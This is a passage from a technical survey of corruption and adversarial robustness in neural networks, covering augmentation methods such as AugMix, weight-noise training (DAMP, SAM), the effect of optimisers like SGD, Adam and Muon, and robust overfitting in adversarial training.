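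On ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4. This score divides the error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the ratios, so a score of 100 means the network does as badly as AlexNet on average. Error on clean images also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%.

Most of AugMix's benefit comes from its blended images. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, blended images alone reduced the error from 26.9% with standard training to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term reduced it to 11.2%. Training on attacked images was much less effective. Averaged over four architectures, adversarial training reduced the error on the same test from 29.0% to 27.2%, while AugMix reduced it to 12.5%.

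### Corruptions unlike the augmentations

Hendrycks and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as changes of contrast and brightness. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution is not enough. For example, blending several shifted copies of a picture produces a result very like motion blur, even though blur is not one of the operations.

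To measure similarity, they describe a transformation $t$ by the average change $f(t)$ that it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

$$\min_{a}\;\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c f(c)\big\|,$$

where $a$ ranges over a large sample of the method's transformations and $c$ over random versions of the corruption. They use the minimum because a few similar examples are enough. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost no training image contained that noise. They then compared 512 augmentation schemes, and for 12 of the 15 corruptions the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6.

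Mintun and colleagues also built a new test set, ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$. They chose the ten corruptions least like those in ImageNet-C from 30 candidates, and set their severity so that a network with standard training had about the same error on both sets. The table gives the percentage error of a ResNet-50. AutoAugment is a mixture of transformations tuned for clean accuracy, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square patch of the image.

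| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian improve results on ImageNet-C by similar amounts, 8.9 and 8.8 points. On the new corruptions in ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$, AugMix still gives an improvement of 5.3 points, but Patch Gaussian gives only 1.1. A change to the training procedure that favours no particular corruption might therefore compare better with augmentation on ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$ than on ImageNet-C.

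Augmentation can also make a network less accurate on some corruptions. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with Gaussian noise. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 92% on shot noise, a similar corruption, but fell from 90% to 72% in fog and from 82% to 57% on images with altered contrast.

They attribute the difference to frequency. Noise has much of its energy at high frequencies, so it changes sharply from one pixel to the next, whereas fog and contrast mostly affect the slow variation across the whole picture. A network that learns to ignore fine detail has to rely more on the slow variation, which fog disturbs. Adversarial training has a similar effect, and after it the same network was 73% accurate in fog. This is a likely reason the attack-trained classifiers on *RobustBench* did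 so badly in fog.

The explanation is incomplete, though. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of a photograph's content.

A wider mixture of augmentations avoids much of the harm. With AutoAugment, accuracy on the corrupted images averaged 86%, compared with 77% for ordinary training, and was lower on only one corruption. In another test, Yin and colleagues trained on all the available corruptions except the one they were testing. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54% to 90%, but accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%. Fog left less room for improvement, but the result also fits Mintun and colleagues' similarity account, since the training set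 contained other kinds of noise but nothing much like fog.

### Multiplying the weights by noise

*Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, Data Augmentation via Multiplicative Perturbations (DAMP), to get similar benefits without choosing any corruptions. Despite its name, DAMP alters no images, so it is a procedure change.

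The idea starts from a single unit, which computes $w\cdot x$ from its inputs. If a corruption adds $e$ to the inputs, then

$$w\cdot(x+e)=\sum_j w_j\Big(1+\frac{e_j}{x_j}\Big)x_j=\big(w\circ(1+e/x)\big)\cdot x,$$

where $\circ$ and the division work coordinate by coordinate. Multiplying the weights by $1+e/x$ has the same effect on the unit as corrupting its input. Take $w=(2,-1)$, $x=(1,4)$ and $e=(0.1,-0.4)$. The corruption changes the unit's value from $-2$ to $-1.4$, and so does multiplying the weights by 1.1 and 0.9.

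DAMP multiplies the weights by random numbers instead. Each update has four steps.

1. Draw a batch and divide it into $M$ equal parts.
2. For each part, draw a multiplier for every weight from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Compute the gradient on that part of the batch at the multiplied weights.
4. Average the $M$ gradients and use the result to update the original weights.

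With $\sigma=0.1$, about 95% of the multipliers lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Drawing them takes almost no time, so DAMP takes about as long as ordinary training.

The algorithm departs from the derivation, in which the exact multipliers depend on the image. If the same corruption is applied to the input $(2,1)$, the multipliers have to be 1.05 and 0.6 instead of 1.1 and 0.9. DAMP draws its multipliers independently of the images, and in the ImageNet runs with ResNet-50, 256 images shared each set. The formula also fails for zero inputs, which are common inside a ReLU network.

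Trinh and colleagues prove a theorem to connect the two. For a corruption $g$ of bounded size, there is one set of multipliers $\xi_g$, shared by all the training images, such that the loss on corrupted images is at most

$$L(w\circ\xi_g) + \tfrac12 C_g\|w\|^2,$$

where the first term is the loss on clean images at the multiplied weights and $C_g$ is a constant. But $\xi_g$ still depends on the corruption, the data and the current weights, and a low average loss under random multipliers does not guarantee a low loss under these particular ones. The proof also assumes that the loss is convex around the current weights, which Trinh and colleagues expect only at the end of training. Their formula for $\xi_g$ divides by the derivative of the training loss with respect to each weight, and by then these derivatives are usually close to zero. The required multipliers may therefore be far from 1,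 and may move the weights out of the region where the loss is convex.

Trinh and colleagues extend their argument from random multipliers to real corruptions by assuming that robustness to easily simulated perturbations transfers to others. They cite evidence that training on Gaussian noise helps with various other corruptions, but the fog results of Yin and colleagues show that such transfer can fail. The theory therefore motivates DAMP, but the case for the method depends on experiments.

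A linear model shows more clearly what the noise does. Since $(w\circ\xi)\cdot x = w\cdot(\xi\circ x)$, multiplying the weights of a model with one output is the same as multiplying each pixel value by a random factor. That is speckle noise, a familiar corruption. With squared error, averaging over the multipliers gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big(y-(w\circ\xi)\cdot x\big)^2=(y-w\cdot x)^2+\sigma^2\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2,$$

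so here DAMP is exactly equivalent to a form of data augmentation. A network has many units, each with its own multipliers, so each unit in effect receives a differently corrupted version of the same input. No single altered image would have that effect.

The same calculation suggests why the noise should be multiplicative. If we add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each weight, the extra term is $\sigma^2\|x\|^2$. This term doesn't depend on $w$, so it doesn't affect which linear model training selects. In deep networks additive noise has some effect, because it passes through later layers, but Trinh and colleagues found it only slightly better than ordinary training and worse than DAMP.

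### The worst-case multiplier

We can also look for the multipliers that raise the loss most, as SAM does with additive changes to the weights. Write the multiplied weights as $w+w\circ\zeta$ with $\|\zeta\|\le\rho$, and let $g$ now stand for the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. To first order, the loss rises by $\zeta\cdot(w\circ g)$, which is largest when $\zeta$ points along $w\circ g$. The weights therefore move by

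$$w\circ\zeta=\rho\,\frac{w^2\circ g}{\|w\circ g\|}.$$

*ASAM* (2021) introduced this step as adaptive SAM. If two weights of 10 and 0.1 have the same gradient, SAM moves both by the same amount, while adaptive SAM moves the larger one 10,000 times as far as the smaller. The scaling was originally meant to address a problem with rescaled weights, not corruptions. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but it changes which weights SAM can reach within its fixed radius.

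DAMP and adaptive SAM are thus the average-case and worst-case versions of the same perturbation. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so with $\sigma=0.1$ DAMP's random vector of relative changes has a length of about 500, while the best radius for adaptive SAM on the same network was 1.5. The random step can be far longer because most random directions are nearly harmless. Like SAM, adaptive SAM doubles the training time.

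### Results without strong augmentation

Trinh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training set) with only random crops and flips. They compared their method with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Dropout also multiplies weights by random zeros and ones, but at the 5% rate used here it should be close to ordinary training. The table gives error in percent, averaged over three runs.

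| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 23.6 | 61.7 | 61.6 |
| SAM | 23.2 | 60.2 | 60.7 |
| Adaptive SAM | 22.8 | 58.9 | 59.2 |
| DAMP | 23.8 | 58.6 | 58.7 |

DAMP matched adaptive SAM on corrupted images with half the computation, although adaptive SAM was a point better on clean ones. DAMP's improvement over dropout shrank only slightly on the new corruptions, from 3.1 points to 2.9, as one would expect from a method that does not imitate particular corruptions.

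AugMix still gains more than DAMP on both test sets. In the experiments by Mintun and colleagues, it reduced the error of the same architecture by 8.9 points on ImageNet-C and 5.3 on ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$. This comparison is rough because the two papers' training settings differ and their baselines are almost four points apart, but DAMP seems to provide about a third of AugMix's benefit on familiar corruptions and about half on unfamiliar ones. DAMP gains less than Patch Gaussian on ImageNet-C and more on ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$.

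DAMP's largest gains were on drawing-like and cartoon versions of the test images, which no list of corruptions would cover. Error fell from 77.4% to 71.1% on the drawing-like versions and from 49.6% to 44.4% on the cartoons. DAMP helped little against adversarial attacks. Its error under FGSM with small perturbations was 88.3%, compared with 90.7% for dropout.

Trinh and colleagues also compared DAMP with training directly on corrupted images, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. In each corrupted-image run, they applied one type of corruption to half the images in each batch. This helped with that corruption but could reduce accuracy on clean images and on other corruptions. DAMP improved accuracy on every corruption and maintained accuracy on clean images. One augmentation, zoom blur (which imitates a camera zooming during the exposure), did better than DAMP on average but reduced accuracy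 on clean and brightened images.

This result favours DAMP partly because the alternatives were narrow, each using a single corruption. Yin and colleagues had already found that this kind of augmentation has side effects. A broad mixture such as AugMix would have been a harder test, since it reduced the average corruption error on CIFAR-100 from 55.6% to 38.3% over four architectures.

### With and without augmentation

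The most informative comparison uses ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer. Transformers usually need heavy augmentation to do well on ImageNet, so a change to the training procedure has more to replace. Trinh and colleagues trained the network with and without two augmentations, RandAugment and MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The table gives error in percent from single runs, all of which used random crops and flips.

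| Training | Epochs | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100 | 28.6 | 65.9 | 64.5 |
| Dropout | 200 | 28.7 | 66.9 | 64.8 |
| DAMP | 100 | 25.5 | 57.9 | 57.0 |
| DAMP | 200 | 23.8 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Adaptive SAM | 100 | 24.0 | 55.1 | 55.6 |
| Dropout with both augmentations | 500 | 20.3 | 44.7 | 40.9 |
| DAMP with both augmentations | 500 | 20.1 | 43.2 | 39.3 |

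Without the two augmentations, DAMP reduced the error on ImageNet-C by 11.3 points after 200 epochs. Adding the augmentations to dropout reduced it by 22.2 points, so DAMP replaced roughly half of the benefit of augmentation. Adaptive SAM did about as well in the same training time.

The augmented runs were also two and a half times as long, which may account for some of their advantage. It probably does not account for all of it, because the error of the dropout network without augmentation rose slightly between 100 and 200 epochs. DAMP improved by 2.3 points over that period and might have improved further with 500 epochs, but it would have needed another 11 points to match dropout with augmentation.

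Part of the improvement on corrupted images comes from better classification overall. Augmentation reduced clean error by 8.5 points and DAMP reduced it by 5.0. A network that makes fewer mistakes on clean images usually makes fewer on corrupted ones. Both methods seem to prevent some of the overfitting that the transformer shows without augmentation.

Augmentation reduced the error on the unfamiliar corruptions of ImageNet-$\overline{\mathrm{C}}$ by 24.0 points, slightly more than on ImageNet-C, so the augmented images' resemblance to the test corruptions cannot explain most of the gain. On this network, DAMP's gain is smaller, and it has no advantage on unfamiliar corruptions to make up for that.

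When training already included augmentation, adding DAMP reduced the error on ImageNet-C by only another 1.5 points, so the benefits of the two methods overlap a great deal but not completely. On the larger ViT-B/16, with both augmentations and equal numbers of epochs, DAMP improved on dropout by about two points. Since DAMP adds almost no computation to training, it is easier to justify as a supplement to augmentation than as a replacement.

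Collecting more photographs is an alternative to weight noise and augmented images, but it seems expensive for the robustness gained. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It measured how often models misclassified an altered image after classifying the original correctly, averaged over six kinds of alteration, including ImageNet-C. This rate was about 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training images and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters. Models trained on more images also tended to be larger, so the two fitted trends do not separate the effects of data and size.

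### Later work on noise

Later work has also combined noise with augmentation. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026), adding Gaussian noise to AugMix training reduced the average error on corrupted images from 62.4% to 60.8%. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes data augmentation as a dominant and consistently helpful approach to corruption robustness. It also finds that robust features become scarcer in deeper layers under Gaussian noise and fog. If that holds generally, giving every layer the same relative noise, as DAMP does, may not be best.

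Li et al. (2024) note in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* that random perturbations had consistently improved generalisation less than worst-case ones. With better ways of generating the noise, random perturbations matched or outperformed SAM. This work concerns generalisation rather than corruptions, but it suggests that plain Gaussian multipliers can be improved.

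One improvement is to make the random noise resemble the effect of real corruptions. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) does this with a network's activations instead of its weights. It records how the activations respond to modified images and injects noise with the same covariance, so units that tend to change together under the modifications also receive correlated noise. This improves robustness and narrows the gap between random and exact perturbations. But somebody has to choose the modifications and run the network on the modified images, which DAMP was meant to avoid.

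## Does the choice of optimiser change robustness when the data stay fixed?

DAMP and SAM compute the gradient at altered weights and then pass it to an ordinary optimiser. Replacing the optimiser is a simpler change, since it needs no new images and little or no extra computation. There are proofs that gradient flow can end at a non-robust network even when a robust one exists, so a different update rule might reach either a more or a less robust network.

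### Three update rules

Plain SGD moves the weights by $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the batch gradient, so a weight with ten times the gradient moves ten times as far.

Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. It keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and another, $v$, of its square, and updates

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+c}$$

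coordinate by coordinate, where $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the averages covered only the latest step, $m/\sqrt{v}$ would be $g/|g|$, the sign of the gradient. Theorists often study this simplified version, sign descent, in place of Adam. RMSProp is a close relative that averages only the squares, and AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

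Muon, which developers now use to train some large language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix $W$. It averages recent gradients into a matrix $M$, factorises it as $M=U\Sigma V^\top$, and replaces every singular value in $\Sigma$ with 1. The update is then $W \leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^\top$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In practice, Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications.

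Suppose the gradient is

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient matrix combines a pattern in which the two inputs act together, with singular value 4, and one in which they oppose each other, with singular value 2. SGD keeps this two-to-one ratio. Sign descent replaces every entry with 1, which leaves only the first pattern. Muon's step is the identity matrix, which contains both patterns equally.

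### One data point

A two-weight model trained on one sample is enough to show that the optimiser can affect robustness. The input is $x=(1,\,0.1)$ and the target is $y=1$. The model outputs $w\cdot x$ and is trained with squared error, starting with both weights at zero.

In gradient descent, each weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so $w$ remains a multiple of $x$ and stops at $x/\|x\|^2=(0.990,\,0.099)$. Sign descent moves both weights by the same amount at every step and, with small enough steps, stops at $(0.909,\,0.909)$. Both solutions output 1, so they fit the sample perfectly.

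The smallest $\ell_2$ change to the input that brings the output to zero has length $1/\|w\|$. This length is 1.005 for gradient descent and 0.778 for sign descent. The second input contributes only 9% of the output in the sign-descent model, but an attacker can use it as effectively as the first.

In this example, sign descent is less robust than gradient descent to an $\ell_\infty$ attacker. The output reaches zero when each input changes by 0.55 for sign descent, compared with 0.918 for gradient descent. Sign descent makes the largest weight as small as possible, but the damage from this attacker depends on the sum of the absolute weights. Muon reaches the same solution as gradient descent here because the weight matrix has only one row, and therefore one singular value, so Muon only rescales the gradient. Muon's update can differ in direction from the gradient only when a layer has several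 outputs.

### SGD and Adam on images

Ma and colleagues compared SGD, Adam and RMSProp on seven image datasets. They tried many learning rates for each optimiser, kept the one with the best clean accuracy on held-out data, and used only random flips as augmentation. The table gives each optimiser's accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Test | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
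| Clean | 90.16 | 90.73 | 90.46 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.007 | 68.66 | 58.54 | 61.52 |
| $\ell_2$ attack, 0.2 | 37.57 | 29.60 | 25.47 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack, 2/255 | 21.27 | 13.93 | 14.03 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack, 4/255 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Clean accuracies were within a percentage point of each other, so a difference in overall quality cannot explain the gaps in robustness. The gap was much larger on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy under moderate noise was 67% for SGD and 29% for Adam, although clean accuracy was almost the same. SGD was slightly behind on a few of the mildest perturbations. Its advantage disappeared against stronger attacks because accuracy was very low with every optimiser. At a perturbation size of 4/255, half the usual limit on CIFAR-10, even the SGD network was right less than 1% of the time.

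To explain the gaps, Ma and colleagues split each image into waves of different frequencies. They deleted more than half of the waves from the training images, either the weakest or those with the highest frequencies, and accuracy on the original test images hardly changed. The deleted frequencies are irrelevant to the task, so the training loss barely constrains how a network responds to them. The researchers then added noise to the test images in one frequency band at a time. Noise in the lowest band hurt all the networks about equally, but noise in higher bands hurt the Adam and RMSProp networks much more.

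A linear model with three pixels shows how sign descent can come to rely on a frequency that never appears in the data. Suppose no training image contains the fastest pattern, $(1,-2,1)$. Every gradient is a linear combination of training images, so no gradient contains the pattern either. For example, the gradient $(3,1,-1)$ has a dot product of $3-2-1=0$ with the pattern. Gradient descent therefore never changes the weight on this pattern. Sign descent does change it, because the signs of the same gradient, $(1,1,-1)$, have a dot product of $-2$ with the pattern. This change doesn't affect the output on any training image, so the loss doesn't correct it.

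In Ma and colleagues' three-pixel experiment, however, the effect was modest, with a worst-case loss about 15% higher for sign descent than for gradient descent. Gradient descent is not ideal either, because it leaves random starting weights on unused patterns unchanged. Weight decay would shrink those weights, but they switched it off in the main comparison, so the robustness gaps they found may not carry over to training recipes that use it.

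They also multiplied bounds on how much each layer can stretch its input, which gives an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. SGD had the lowest bound on all seven datasets, but the differences in the bound did not match the size of the robustness gaps. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound was only 4% above SGD's, but its accuracy averaged over three kinds of perturbation was ten points lower. The Lipschitz constant alone is also weak evidence about robustness, because scaling up the logits increases it.

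### An earlier theoretical case

Khoury (2020) constructed a more extreme case in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*. The first feature of every sample equals its label, two more features always equal 1, and each training sample has at least one further feature that is zero in all the other training samples. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam give weights of equal size to all features that occur in training. SGD reaches the shortest weight vector that fits the data, and this vector relies mainly on the first feature.

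With 100 samples of each class, a correct prediction from the adaptive solution stays correct when every feature changes by up to 0.005, compared with about 0.25 for the SGD solution. As the number of samples grows, these limits tend to 0 and 1/4. A classifier that used only the first feature would tolerate changes of up to 1, so SGD doesn't find the most robust solution either. The adaptive solution also classifies every new sample as positive, so it fails on clean inputs too, unlike the Adam networks of Ma and colleagues.

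Khoury's experiments on images give less support for SGD. Khoury measured accuracy averaged over a range of attack budgets. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the average under $\ell_2$ attacks was 0.17 for SGD, Adam and RMSProp, and 0.19 for Adagrad, another adaptive method. On handwritten digits, RMSProp had the highest average under $\ell_\infty$ attacks (0.33, compared with 0.22 for SGD), while SGD had the highest under $\ell_2$ attacks.

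The difference may come from how each study tuned its learning rates. Khoury chose the learning rates that gave the most robust networks on held-out data, while Ma and colleagues chose those that gave the best clean accuracy. Part of SGD's advantage could therefore come from choosing learning rates for clean accuracy, and tuning Adam's learning rate for robustness might recover some of it. The two studies also used different networks and attacks, so this remains a guess.

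### Muon on corrupted images and text

Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained two image classifiers on ImageNet and two small language models on web text. In each comparison, they fixed the architecture, data and training length, and tuned the learning rate for each optimiser. They tested the classifiers on ImageNet-C and the language models on text in which a program had inserted, deleted, swapped or mistyped letters. They scored the language models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better. They left SGD out of the language-model comparison because it trains such models poorly.

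| Model | Score | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | accuracy, % | 31.85 | 28.49 | 32.17 |
| ViT-S | accuracy, % | 49.22 | 54.12 | 55.84 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | perplexity | – | 39.70 | 37.89 |
| GPT-2 Medium, 354 million parameters | perplexity | – | 33.64 | 31.92 |

Muon has the best average in every row. It beats Adam by 3.7 points on the convolutional network and 1.7 on the vision transformer, and its perplexity is about 5% lower on both language models. On the convolutional network, it beats SGD by only 0.3 points, which is close to the variation between runs, and SGD does slightly better on blur and digital distortions. The result for the larger language model comes from a single run.

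A transformer trained with SGD was almost five points less accurate on the corrupted images than one trained with Adam, so the ranking that Ma and colleagues found for convolutional networks does not hold in general. They also tested a transformer themselves, training only the final layers of an existing network. In that test, SGD was about a point more accurate than Adam under the weakest $\ell_2$ attack, and every network scored zero under the stronger ones.

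### More robust, or just better trained?

As with DAMP, some of the gain on corrupted inputs may come from a better model overall. Muon reaches a given training loss almost twice as fast as Adam or SGD, according to work that Ruan and colleagues cite, so after the same number of steps the Muon model may have a lower training loss. If its perplexity were also 5% lower on clean text, the typing errors would have raised both models' perplexity by the same proportion, and Muon would have no robustness advantage.

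The table of robustness results doesn't include results on clean inputs, so we can't rule out that the scores mostly reflect the models' general quality. If they did, we would expect the ranking of SGD and Adam to change with the architecture, as other researchers have found in ordinary training, and it does. A fairer test would compare models with equal clean accuracy, as Ma and colleagues nearly did, or measure how much each model's score drops when the input is corrupted.

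Ruan and colleagues offer further evidence from margins, where the margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. In the last layer of ViT-S, the average margin was 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD. The main text says these were measured on corrupted data, but the appendix says they were measured on clean data. If the appendix is right, the margins fit the explanation that Muon trains a better model generally.

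Their theorem does compare margins at equal training loss. It assumes $m$ groups of $n$ classes each, such as dogs divided into breeds. Each class has one noiseless input, with value $a$ on a coordinate shared by its group and value $b\ge a$ on a coordinate of its own. A linear classifier starts from zero and trains with infinitely small steps and no momentum, and $m$ and $n$ grow large together. Under these assumptions, Muon's average margin is always larger than that of sign descent, which stands in for Adam. It is also larger than gradient descent's until the loss becomes exponentially small.

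The reason is the same as in the two-by-two example above. Training has to separate the groups and also the classes within each group. Let $\rho$ be the strength of the first separation divided by that of the second. Then

$$\rho_{\text{Muon}}=\sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}},\qquad \rho_{\text{Adam}}=1+\frac{an}{b}.$$

With 100 groups of 100 classes and $a=b$, these are about 10 and 101. Adam reaches a low loss largely by separating the groups, which leaves classes in the same group close together. At a loss of 0.1, the margin is about 10.5 for Muon and 6.9 for Adam.

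But a larger gap between logits does not always mean that the input has to change more. By symmetry, two classes in the same group have equal weights on every coordinate except their own two, where the weights differ by some amount $k$ in opposite directions. Their logits differ by $kb$, and the smallest $\ell_2$ change that closes the gap is

$$\frac{kb}{k\sqrt2}=\frac{b}{\sqrt2}.$$

Muon's larger $k$ cancels out, so this distance is the same for all three optimisers. In this model, the larger margin protects against noise added to the logits, but doesn't make it harder to change the input so that the model misclassifies one breed of dog as another.

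### Muon in adversarial training

One can also change the optimiser when training on attacked images. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$ attacks, choosing one norm for each batch. They measured union robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly under all of the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. The attack was one of the PGD variants in AutoAttack. The first five rows are for CIFAR-10, and all figures are for the best checkpoint of each run.

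| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 40.37 | 36.53 | 39.27 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 37.74 | 37.15 | 37.89 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 36.51 | 34.65 | 39.15 |
| ViT-B | 29.62 | 12.02 | 27.03 |
| ViT-L | 32.50 | 11.23 | 28.18 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 20.17 | 2.49 | 16.21 |

Muon beats AdamW in every comparison, but it clearly beats SGD only on the largest convolutional network. SGD leads by four points on ImageNet, where the test used 2,000 images. AdamW's very low scores on transformers reflect failed training more than brittleness, since those networks reached only about 27% clean accuracy. Tuning may also matter, because the paper lists one initial learning rate for all the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, although the three optimisers take steps of very different sizes. Yan and colleagues attribute Muon's ImageNet result partly to insufficient tuning.

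The stopping point could matter far more than the optimiser. On WideResNet-34-20, Muon's union accuracy fell from 39.15% at the best checkpoint to 11.10% at the end of training. In the same framework, SAM reached 40.64% on WideResNet-34-10, higher than all three optimisers in the table.

The paper also gives AutoAttack results for WideResNet-34-10 trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with 46.71% for Muon and 44.11% for SGD. These figures are identical to those under the single PGD variant. AutoAttack's four attacks together usually break some additional images, so it is safer to treat the figures as results for the single attack.

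### The spectral-norm bound

Yan and colleagues support their experiments with a bound on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Muon's step $UV^\top$ has a spectral norm of 1. With weight decay $\lambda$, the update is $W \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)W-\eta\,UV^\top$, so

$$\|W_{\text{new}}\|\le(1-\eta\lambda)\,\|W\|+\eta .$$

If the norm is above $1/\lambda$, the next one must be smaller, and if it is below $1/\lambda$, it stays below. The norm therefore never exceeds the larger of $1/\lambda$ and its starting value. The experiments used $\lambda=0.0005$, which gives a ceiling of 2,000, or about 2,200 after allowing for the approximation of $UV^\top$. The largest norms measured in training were between about 1 and 55.

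The product of all the layers' norm ceilings is an upper bound on how much a simple feedforward network can magnify a change to its input. For ten layers, this bound is about $10^{33}$, so a network would need a margin of roughly $7\times10^{32}$ to guarantee a correct answer under an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.5. Even if every layer had a norm of 5, the product would be almost ten million. Yan and colleagues therefore present the bound as a statement about stability, not a usable certificate.

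It doesn't separate the optimisers clearly either. A step of sign descent on a matrix with $p$ rows and $q$ columns has a spectral norm of at most $\sqrt{pq}$, so the same argument gives a higher but still finite ceiling of $\sqrt{pq}/\lambda$. The measured norms do not match the robustness results, since AdamW had the smallest spectral norms on PreActResNet-18 but the lowest robust accuracy. The ratio of each matrix's largest singular value to its smallest matched better. It was about 5 for SGD and Muon and grew to about 50 for AdamW. With only three optimisers, this correlation is weak evidence of a cause.

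### Size of the effect

Training on attacked images affects robustness much more than the choice of optimiser does. Yan and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 without attacked images, and it classified 2.34% of images correctly under 100 steps of $\ell_\infty$ PGD. With attacked images, the figures were 48.07% for SGD, 47.03% for Muon and 41.76% for AdamW. Attacked images therefore added at least 39 points with every optimiser, while the best and worst optimisers were about 6 points apart.

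Training on attacked samples can also reduce the differences between optimisers. Khoury proved this for linear regression with an $\ell_2$ attacker, where the adversarial loss contains a penalty on the length of the weight vector $w$. For almost every attack budget, only one $w$ minimises that loss, even when infinitely many fit the clean data, so any optimiser that minimises the loss reaches the same solution. In experiments on handwritten digits, the averages under $\ell_\infty$ attacks ranged from 0.22 to 0.33 across five optimisers after ordinary training, and from 0.61 to 0.66 after adversarial training.

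The comparison is less one-sided for common corruptions. Muon's 3.7-point gain over Adam on ResNet-18 is about two fifths of the 8.9 points that AugMix added to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. But Adam is a poor baseline for convolutional networks, which engineers usually train with SGD. Muon's gain over SGD is 0.3 points.

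## In adversarial training, how much comes from more data and how much from better optimisation?

The steep fall in robust accuracy that Yan and colleagues saw late in a Muon run is common in adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called it robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. After a certain point, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling, but the network gets worse on attacked test images. Ordinary training rarely has this problem. Both more data and a different training procedure can reduce robust overfitting, so adversarial training allows a fairly direct comparison of the two. Every network in the comparison trains on attacked images, and the extra samples are additional images to which the attack is applied.

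### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Its robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, at 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Lowering the learning rate more gradually didn't prevent the decline. Wider networks were more robust overall, but they also overfitted.

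The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means attacking some held-out images during training and keeping the weights that do best on them. With 1,000 held-out images, Rice and colleagues came within 0.2 points of the best checkpoint.

Much of the progress that newer methods had reported turned out to depend on the stopping point. The leading method at the time, TRADES, minimises

$$L(w;x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),$$

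where $p(x)$ is the network's vector of class probabilities and the divergence KL measures how much the attack changes it. The published robust accuracy of TRADES was 56.6%. With the same architecture and the same attack, plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7%. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

They also tried other remedies on a smaller network, where plain adversarial training reached 53.3% at its best checkpoint. Penalties on the weights, Cutout (which blanks out a square of the image) and mixup gave best scores between 51.4% and 53.7%. Only adding unlabelled photographs clearly helped, with a best score of 59.8%. Part of that figure is luck, because accuracy with the added photographs varied by several points from epoch to epoch and averaged 52.9% at the end of training.

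### Perturbing the weights as well as the images

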